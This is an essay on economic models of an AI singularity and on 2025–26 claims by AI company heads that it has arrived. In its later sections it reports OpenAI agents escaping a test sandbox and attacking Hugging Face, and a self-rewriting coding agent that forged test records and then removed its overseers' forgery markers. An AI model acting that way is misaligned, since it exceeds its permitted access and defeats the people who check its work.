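Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of Nordhaus's simulations, in which the number of workers is constant, technology makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Capital slowly takes a larger share of income and growth accelerates, although the pace of innovation never changes. The feedback comes from people investing part of what machines produce in more machines.

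Nordhaus looked for signs of this process in the United States. The working paper reports six tests:

| What he looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| An elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity growth | No |
| A rising share of income for capital | Yes, but the threshold is about a century away |
| An accelerating rise in capital relative to output | No |
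| A rising share of information technology in capital | Yes, but the threshold is more than a century away |
| Faster productivity growth outside information technology | No |

Two tests pointed weakly towards a singularity, three pointed against it, and one was unclear. The last test addressed an objection from Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, who thought official statistics missed much of what Silicon Valley was producing. If computers were improving much more than the statistics showed, productivity in the industries that used them should have grown surprisingly fast, but up to 2014 it had not.

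Nordhaus tentatively concluded that the Singularity was not near, a reply to Kurzweil's title. According to the published introduction, which Climateer Investing's *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, the tests could also give early warning of an approaching Singularity.

The tests are good evidence that decades of cheaper computing had not set off an economic singularity. They are less reliable as an early warning, because the century-long estimates extend slow trends and the elasticity may change when machines learn to do new things. In Nordhaus's example, output per pilot doubles when an aircraft goes from two pilots to one but becomes infinite when it goes from one to none, so data from the first change would give little warning of the second.

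### Two kinds of explosion

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguished two things people call a singularity. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite on every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite on a definite date, as population did in von Foerster's formula.

They put Kurzweil in the first group, which fits his double exponential, and Vinge in the second, although Vinge never meant that anything would become infinite.

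The simplest route to Type I is to automate all production of goods. Machines can then build more machines without workers, and each improvement in technology raises the rate at which they multiply. Automating research can lead to Type II, as a small version of the model shows.

Let A be the level of technology, with output proportional to A, and let R be the number of researchers. Ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so suppose the growth rate of A is proportional to R/√A. When technology is four times as advanced, it takes twice as many researchers to keep growth at the same rate.

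If the researchers are people and their number rises by 1 per cent a year, growth settles at 2 per cent, because √A then also rises by 1 per cent a year. Suppose instead that the researchers are machines, and that the economy can afford them in proportion to its output. When technology is four times as advanced, the economy can afford four times as many researchers but needs only twice as many to keep growth steady, so the growth rate doubles. If growth starts at 2 per cent, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/100)², where t is the number of years since machines replaced people.

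| Year | Output with human researchers | Output with machine researchers | Growth rate with machine researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 50 | 2.7 | 4 | 4% |
| 75 | 4.5 | 16 | 8% |
| 90 | 6.0 | 100 | 20% |
| 99 | 7.2 | 10,000 | 200% |
| 100 | 7.4 | infinite | infinite |

For the first fifty years, this economy would look ordinary to anyone who didn't know the equation. It reaches Nordhaus's threshold only ten years before the end.

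### One task that still needs people

If people must instead still do a tenth of the work in every research project, such as running trials on patients, the researchers can all move to that work and complete ten times as many projects. Adding more machines would not increase the number further.

If people must still do an essential tenth of the work, growth does not become infinite, even with unlimited machines for the other nine tenths. It starts at 20 per cent a year, falls to 11 per cent after ten years and eventually returns to 2 per cent. In the end the economy is a hundred times as rich as it would otherwise have been.

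If automation also removes 5 per cent of the remaining human work each year, growth settles at about 12 per cent. Growth explodes only if automation removes the work faster and faster.

All this assumes that nothing can make up for the missing human work. If the elasticity is exactly 1, more of one task can partly make up for less of another. Aghion and colleagues showed that output can then become infinite with only half the tasks automated. Their published proof contained an error, which Trammell found and corrected. Charles Jones later added a note to his copy of the chapter, linking to what he called an "elegant proof" by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

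Even complete automation might not produce growth without limit, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than machine researchers multiply. As Aghion and his co-authors put it, AI may solve a problem with the fishermen, "but it would not change what is in the pond". Physical limits matter too. The fastest supercomputer they cite, from 2016, was nearly 200 billion times as fast as Colossus, the machine Good had used at Bletchley Park, yet economic growth had not accelerated. Power stations had improved only modestly, and thermodynamics limits how much more they can improve.

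### Who would own the result

Trammell and Patel's essay of 29 December 2025 starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next unless wars or heavy taxes interrupt it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past because the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was below 1, so when rich people accumulated more capital, they lowered the return on it and raised wages. The essay cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital had not been a good substitute for labour in the United States.

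Sufficiently advanced AI and robots would remove that correction. Nearly all income would then go to owners, and the richest would pull further ahead because they save more and can buy into private companies that others can't. Scott Alexander's argument for a permanent underclass assumed equal returns for everyone, which would leave a thousandfold gap unchanged. If small savers earned 10 per cent a year and the very rich earned 12, and everyone reinvested all their returns, that gap would grow to about six thousandfold after a century.

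The essay measures income inequality on the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same income and 1 means one person has all of it. The United States scores 0.42 before redistribution. Trammell and Patel suggest that with full automation this might rise to 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Owning a house would not help much, since a modest home near Kansas City, for example, does not help produce chips or robots.

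They recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide so that owners can't avoid it by moving their investments. They admit that this would slow growth more than such a tax does today, because growth in the world they describe comes from saving.

Better Than Random's review, *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, calls the essay "mildly controversial". The technology analyst Ben Thompson asked whether inequality would matter if robots made everything people wanted, according to TBPN Digest's *AI Inequality and the 22nd Century* (2026). His question is reasonable for the bottom row of the elasticity table, where workers have 1 per cent of the income and live fifty times better, but it leaves out power. Trammell and Patel want to spread ownership of capital itself, partly to keep a few owners from deciding everything for everyone else.

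On 3 January 2026 they added a note "for the economists", conceding that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, could avoid discouraging saving in a simple version of such an economy. But ownership would still become completely concentrated, so they continued to argue for taxing the largest fortunes more heavily.

### Estimates from 2026

Trammell and Patel made no claim about when full automation would arrive. In recent models of AI and growth, outcomes range from a small rise in output to infinite output within a few years.

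Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, argue that the tasks machines can't yet do are "weak links" that will hold growth back for a long time. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) reports that they attribute about half of past growth to automation. Jones explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He adds that weak links may slow the benefits of AI and speed up its dangers, since an attacker needs to break only one link.

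Jones calculates that infinite software would make the United States only about 2 per cent richer, because software is about 2 per cent of its economy. The calculation works for the jobs that software does now, but it would badly underestimate the gain from a program that could also do the work of engineers and lawyers, whose output is counted in other sectors.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites two projections from Jones and Tonetti's paper: output 4 per cent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The blogger expects growth of at least 30 per cent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner.

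Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a very different result using a model with two feedback loops. Better technology in one field speeds up research in others, and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if the loops together are stronger than the tendency for ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough.

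That condition is the main point of dispute with Jones and Tonetti. Trammell (2026) added another condition in July in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objecting that standard models let any number of researchers work usefully at once. Today's engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many joined the team, because some tests have to wait for the results of others. If ways of dividing up research improve too slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

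Trammell still expects an explosion, but thinks researchers have barely studied this limit. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording when the extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. Until somebody runs this experiment, the six-year figure is better evidence that an explosion is possible than of when it would happen.

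### Good's loop without Vinge's horizon

The economists' singularity has the same kind of feedback loop as Good's intelligence explosion. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* uses returns to scale to restate the old question of whether the gains shrink with each round. Economists also include a loop that Good didn't need, in which machines produce the wealth that pays for more machines.

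But Vinge's Singularity could happen without an economic one. Aghion and his co-authors considered a case in which a machine improves its own intelligence without limit. If production still needs physical work that the machine can't speed up, output may hardly change.

Economists also don't claim that the future becomes unforeseeable. Their models give wages, interest rates and growth rates for the years after full automation, and Trammell and Patel even design an inheritance tax. This work, like talk of a permanent underclass, assumes that people will still own things and collect taxes.

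Nordhaus came closest to Vinge's worry at the end of the working paper, where he listed superintelligent machines among the adversaries people might face. He concluded that humans would still have at least one occupation, working out how to protect themselves from the machines.

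## Company heads who say it has arrived, 2025 and 2026

Anyone can check Nordhaus's threshold for an economic singularity against the growth figures. The heads of AI companies who say that the Singularity is here, or nearly here, have offered nothing so definite. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described its timing in three ways:

- In June 2025 he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."
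- In a podcast of 25 July 2026 he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity."
- In a podcast released on 6 December 2026 he said that "we are on the eve of the singularity".

An eve normally comes before the day, so at least one of these needs explaining.

### The gentle version

The first statement opens Altman's blog post *The Gentle Singularity*. He went on to say that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", so by his own account nobody had built it yet. He also wrote that ChatGPT was in some sense already more powerful than any human who had ever lived, citing the hundreds of millions of people who relied on it every day. That number measures how widely ChatGPT is used rather than how capable it is.

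Altman thought a feedback loop had begun because AI tools were helping researchers to build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also described two other loops, in which income from AI pays for more data centres, and robots might one day dig the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots. Kahn (2025) wrote in *Past the event horizon?*, for *Fortune*, that people in AI use "takeoff" for the moment when AI begins to improve itself, and placed Altman among those who expect a slow takeoff. Some people on social media accused Altman of hype.

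Altman expected much of ordinary life to survive. "In the most important ways, the 2030s may not be wildly different", he wrote, because people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. In other ways, he thought the decade would be unlike any before it. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought people would get used to the wonders and find new things to do.

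This differs greatly from Vinge, who wanted a word for the point where a smooth, simple model fails. Altman wrote that progress looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is "one smooth curve". That is a fair description of exponential growth, which has no special point that could be called an event horizon.

Physics gives Altman's metaphor some support. In the standard theory, someone falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing unusual while crossing the horizon, but couldn't turn back. It is a good image for a change that people hardly feel and can't reverse, although the person in the black hole would not survive.

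Altman found it hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035, and suggested that they might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. He was fairly confident that humans would be there to enjoy these discoveries, whereas Vinge doubted it.

The essay's pleasant future depends on superintelligence continuing to serve people. Altman's plan was first to solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably acts on what people really want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and keep it from becoming too concentrated in any person, company or country. He therefore kept Good's condition about control, but gave no reason to think that anyone would meet it by the 2030s.

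His view of abundance was close to Kurzweil's. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and thought that with those two and good governance people could in theory have anything else. He also expected the cost of intelligence to fall to near the cost of electricity. He described such intelligence as "too cheap to meter", a phrase that an American official had used in 1954 about future electricity. In the essay he promises both superhuman minds and the riches that Vinge expected if such minds never came.

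### In it, then on the eve of it

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the agents were looking for models and data to help them complete the test.

Altman's second statement came out a few days after OpenAI disclosed this, in *How to Start a Startup* (Morse, 2026), an episode of the podcast *Relentless*. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), Altman said he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at lunch "in a very not-serious way", and he expected it to be "awesome for the world". He didn't name an event that had brought it about. In the fuller account on a Chinese financial news site, 华尔街见闻's *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！*, he said everything was growing exponentially and no single moment felt like a tipping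 point.

By December Sam Altman sounded more worried. He said on the podcast of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that people in San Francisco were right about the Singularity being close, according to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week earlier, he and his colleague Greg Brockman had proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes his reason, that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He added that "things that we can't understand may also be harder for us to control".

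In his 2025 essay, Altman wrote that nobody knew how far beyond human intelligence AI could go, "but we are about to find out". Eighteen months later he returned to Vinge's concern about minds that people can't understand, and proposed holding such minds back until people could keep up. As a "natural-born tech accelerationist", he regretted having to ask for this limit, but he said his confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high".

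He thought the limit could be temporary because he expected people to get smarter too. In effect, he was waiting for intelligence amplification, which Vinge had also hoped would be gentler.

It is less clear who would set the limit. Sanders writes that governments would have to, while Stanciuc reports that Altman wanted the AI companies to agree on it among themselves. Vinge objected to bans because he thought someone else would build such a system first. A shared limit answers that objection only if everyone who could build one accepts the limit.

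Altman was still optimistic about wealth. He told the podcast that the common cold would disappear, that the next models might invent nanobots or space elevators, and that society would get much richer even though GDP might fall. GDP can fall while people get richer if prices drop enough. If people buy twice as much of everything at a third of the price, total spending falls by a third, but GDP adjusted for falling prices would double.

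### Can all three be true?

Each of Altman's statements makes sense under some definition, but the second and third conflict under all of the obvious ones.

| If the word means | Past the event horizon (2025) | In it (July 2026) | On the eve of it (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds smarter than people exist | True if there was no turning back | False | True if they arrive soon |
| AI improves itself without people | True if there was no turning back | False | True if this happens soon |
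| A period of very fast progress in AI | True | True | False |

The two July entries are marked "false" because in December Altman spoke of models becoming much smarter than people, and of pressing the button on full self-improvement, as still to come.

A traveller who has crossed a black hole's horizon hasn't yet reached the singularity at its centre. All three statements can therefore be true, but only if "the singularity" meant the whole black hole in July and just its centre in December. More likely, Altman was speaking loosely in both podcasts, and in December he was agreeing with a phrase that other people were already using.

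### Foothills and self-driving cars

Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, spoke of the singularity on 19 May 2026, at the end of more than two hours of Google announcements that included a new search box and smart glasses. In his closing line, as quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), he said he thought people would one day look back and see that "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity".

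The sentence is a guess about how people will later see the present, and "foothills" implies that the singularity is still ahead. Other reports dropped some of this caution. Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, shortened it to "We're at the foothills of the singularity". *马斯克和奥尔特曼达成共识：人类已迈入AI奇点时代* (2026), on the Chinese site 凤凰网, changed "foothills" to an "embryonic form" of the singularity.

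Hassabis was less clear a few hours later, when he told Albergotti that to him the word "means the era that we're in", which would mean the singularity had already begun. McDowell (2026) reports that he returned to his original wording at Stanford in June, saying that people would see it this way in ten years' time. He was more precise about the technology in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), where he still broadly expects human-level AI around 2030, possibly in 2029, and describes what the laboratories have now as "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents make engineers much more productive.

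Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has been much less cautious. According to Axios, his claims that the Singularity has begun date to January 2026. In late July he replied "We are in the Singularity" to a list of recent events. According to 华尔街见闻, the list consisted of the Hugging Face attack, many previously unknown software flaws found with Anthropic's AI, and three mathematical results, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. On 31 July he gave a reason: "AI is already superhuman at many things."

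His premise is true, but it is too weak to support his conclusion. Calculating machines were already superhuman at arithmetic in the nineteenth century. The mathematical discoveries are far more impressive, because they are new knowledge and mathematics is part of designing AI. But Good's definition requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, and Vinge's requires a mind smarter than people, not just superhuman performance on particular tasks.

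Musk posted about the subject at least twice more on 22 November. srmanuel (2026) shared a news item about both posts in *Welcome to the Singularity*, on the forum Free Republic. In one, Musk wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about a claimed 25-fold improvement in the safety of Tesla's self-driving software. In the other, he wrote that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". Only the second post, if correct, describes the Singularity in Vinge's sense.

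### What the news told its readers

Most people came across these statements in news reports, which had to explain "singularity" in a sentence or two. The explanations differed, and whether Altman was right depended on which one a report used.

ABC News described the singularity as a threshold at which AI can improve itself, setting off rapid progress that may be hard to fully control. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, in *Fortune*) described it as the point where AI surpasses humans. Sanders, in *Newsweek*, described it as a turning point where AI advances so rapidly that it "transcends human control and comprehension".

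Altman's claim in July was at least partly right by the ABC definition, since AI was already helping to build its successors. By the *Fortune* definition, whether the claim was right depends on whether AI has to surpass people at some things or at everything. By the *Newsweek* definition, either the claim was wrong or his December proposal for limits came too late to be useful.

None of these definitions includes wealth, immortality or gadgets, so they are closer to Good's and Vinge's ideas than the cartoons were. The reporters were less reliable about who had said what. Quiroz-Gutierrez credited Kurzweil with the idea that progress becomes impossible to predict. That was Vinge's claim, and in 2005 Kurzweil thought it was possible to see beyond the Singularity. The report on 凤凰网 dates the idea of the Singularity to Kurzweil in 2005, 22 years after Vinge's article in *Omni*.

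*Fortune* also asked Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, whether the Hugging Face attack showed that the Singularity had arrived. He said it didn't. Escaping the test environment would be one part of the Singularity, he argued, but the AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, and "that didn't happen at all". The models were still trying to finish a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

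Jackson was right about the attack, but he was using yet another definition. Vinge's Singularity requires superhuman intelligence but not independence, so a superhuman mind that obeyed every order would count. A fairly stupid program would not, even if it spread by itself and resisted removal. The better objection is that skilled people also break into computer systems, so a successful break-in doesn't by itself show superhuman intelligence.

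### Is the loop running?

The claims about self-improvement are easier to test than the claims that a new era has begun, because AI companies have started to measure how much of their research AI does.

In September 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote, in the first of two reports titled *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the second report (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the results were uneven. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring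 training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

A rough calculation shows how far this could speed up research. Suppose a project consists entirely of tasks that take a person equally long, the agents finish 46 per cent of them instantly, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project then takes 54 per cent of the time, so it goes 1.85 times as fast. With March's figure it would have gone 1.3 times as fast. In a project made up only of the code that agents find hard, the gain would still be just 1.33 times. These are the same weak links that worry Jones and Tonetti. (The calculation leaves out experiments that nobody would have tried without agents, which could make the real gain larger, and the time people spend checking results, which would make it smaller.)

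In its September report, OpenAI also expected overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set the priorities, judged the results and decided whether to scale up a system.

The agents are also expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, or about $600,000 over a 250-day working year. Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day. Some of the acceleration therefore comes from increased spending, which is part of Kurzweil's law but not of Good's argument.

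A second kind of evidence comes from testing the models that the research produces. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) drew on evaluations of public models by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and found that models are quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research.

Good's loop would produce rapid improvement, but so could better training methods, which people might find with or without much help from AI. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI capabilities began to improve faster around the time developers introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The developers had changed their training methods and let the models use more computing power for each answer. On one test, which allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, Epoch AI found no acceleration.

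Kahn describes a small experiment that isolates the loop better. Researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI built a coding agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, that rewrites its own program. In each round it analysed a record of its performance, proposed one change and retook a standard programming test. Every version that still worked went into an archive, so the agent could return to an older one if later changes didn't help. After 80 rounds its score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent.

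So an AI can improve itself for many rounds, at least on a test with a fixed maximum score. This loop was much narrower than Good's, because the agent rewrote only the program around a language model, not the model itself. The agent's behavior also raised a problem with Good's condition that the machine be docile. It sometimes forged records of tests it hadn't run. When the researchers rewarded it for doing this less often, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect the forgeries.

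To confirm that Good's loop is operating in the laboratories, someone would have to show that each generation of AI speeds up work on the next enough to keep the gains from shrinking, after allowing for extra money and computers. OpenAI's task figures measure how much work the agents do, and METR's evaluations measure what the models can do, but neither shows how much of the improvement the agents caused. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, which may make the agents' contribution harder to determine.

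The self-improvement loop has clearly begun in Altman's "larval" sense. It has grown a good deal since he used the word, but as of December 2026 it still needs people.

### What the speakers gain

All three men lead, or have led, companies that benefit if the public believes them. OpenAI needs investors to pay for its data centres, and Altman assures them in the 2025 essay that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us". In July he also used the word to present an alarming month as the arrival of something wonderful, and contrasted his vision with "quite terrifying" ones from rivals he didn't name. His December call for limits is harder to explain as salesmanship, since they would restrict his own product, but limits on every company would hurt OpenAI less than stopping alone.

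Musk's financial interest is clearest in the post about cars, because Tesla sells the software he was praising. Hassabis was the most open about his reasons. He told Axios that he had chosen terms that were "a little bit provocative" to get governments, economists and the public to prepare for more powerful AI. He told Albergotti that he and his colleagues had debated the closing line, which also gave a long list of products a grand ending.

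A motive for making a claim doesn't make it false, and some people in the industry have changed jobs to act on the same idea. In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several other leading researchers left to start Discovery Loop, which intends to automate AI research and to try its system first on its own AI designs. Their decision is better evidence of what insiders expect than a remark on a podcast, though they still have Google's support in the form of money and computing power.
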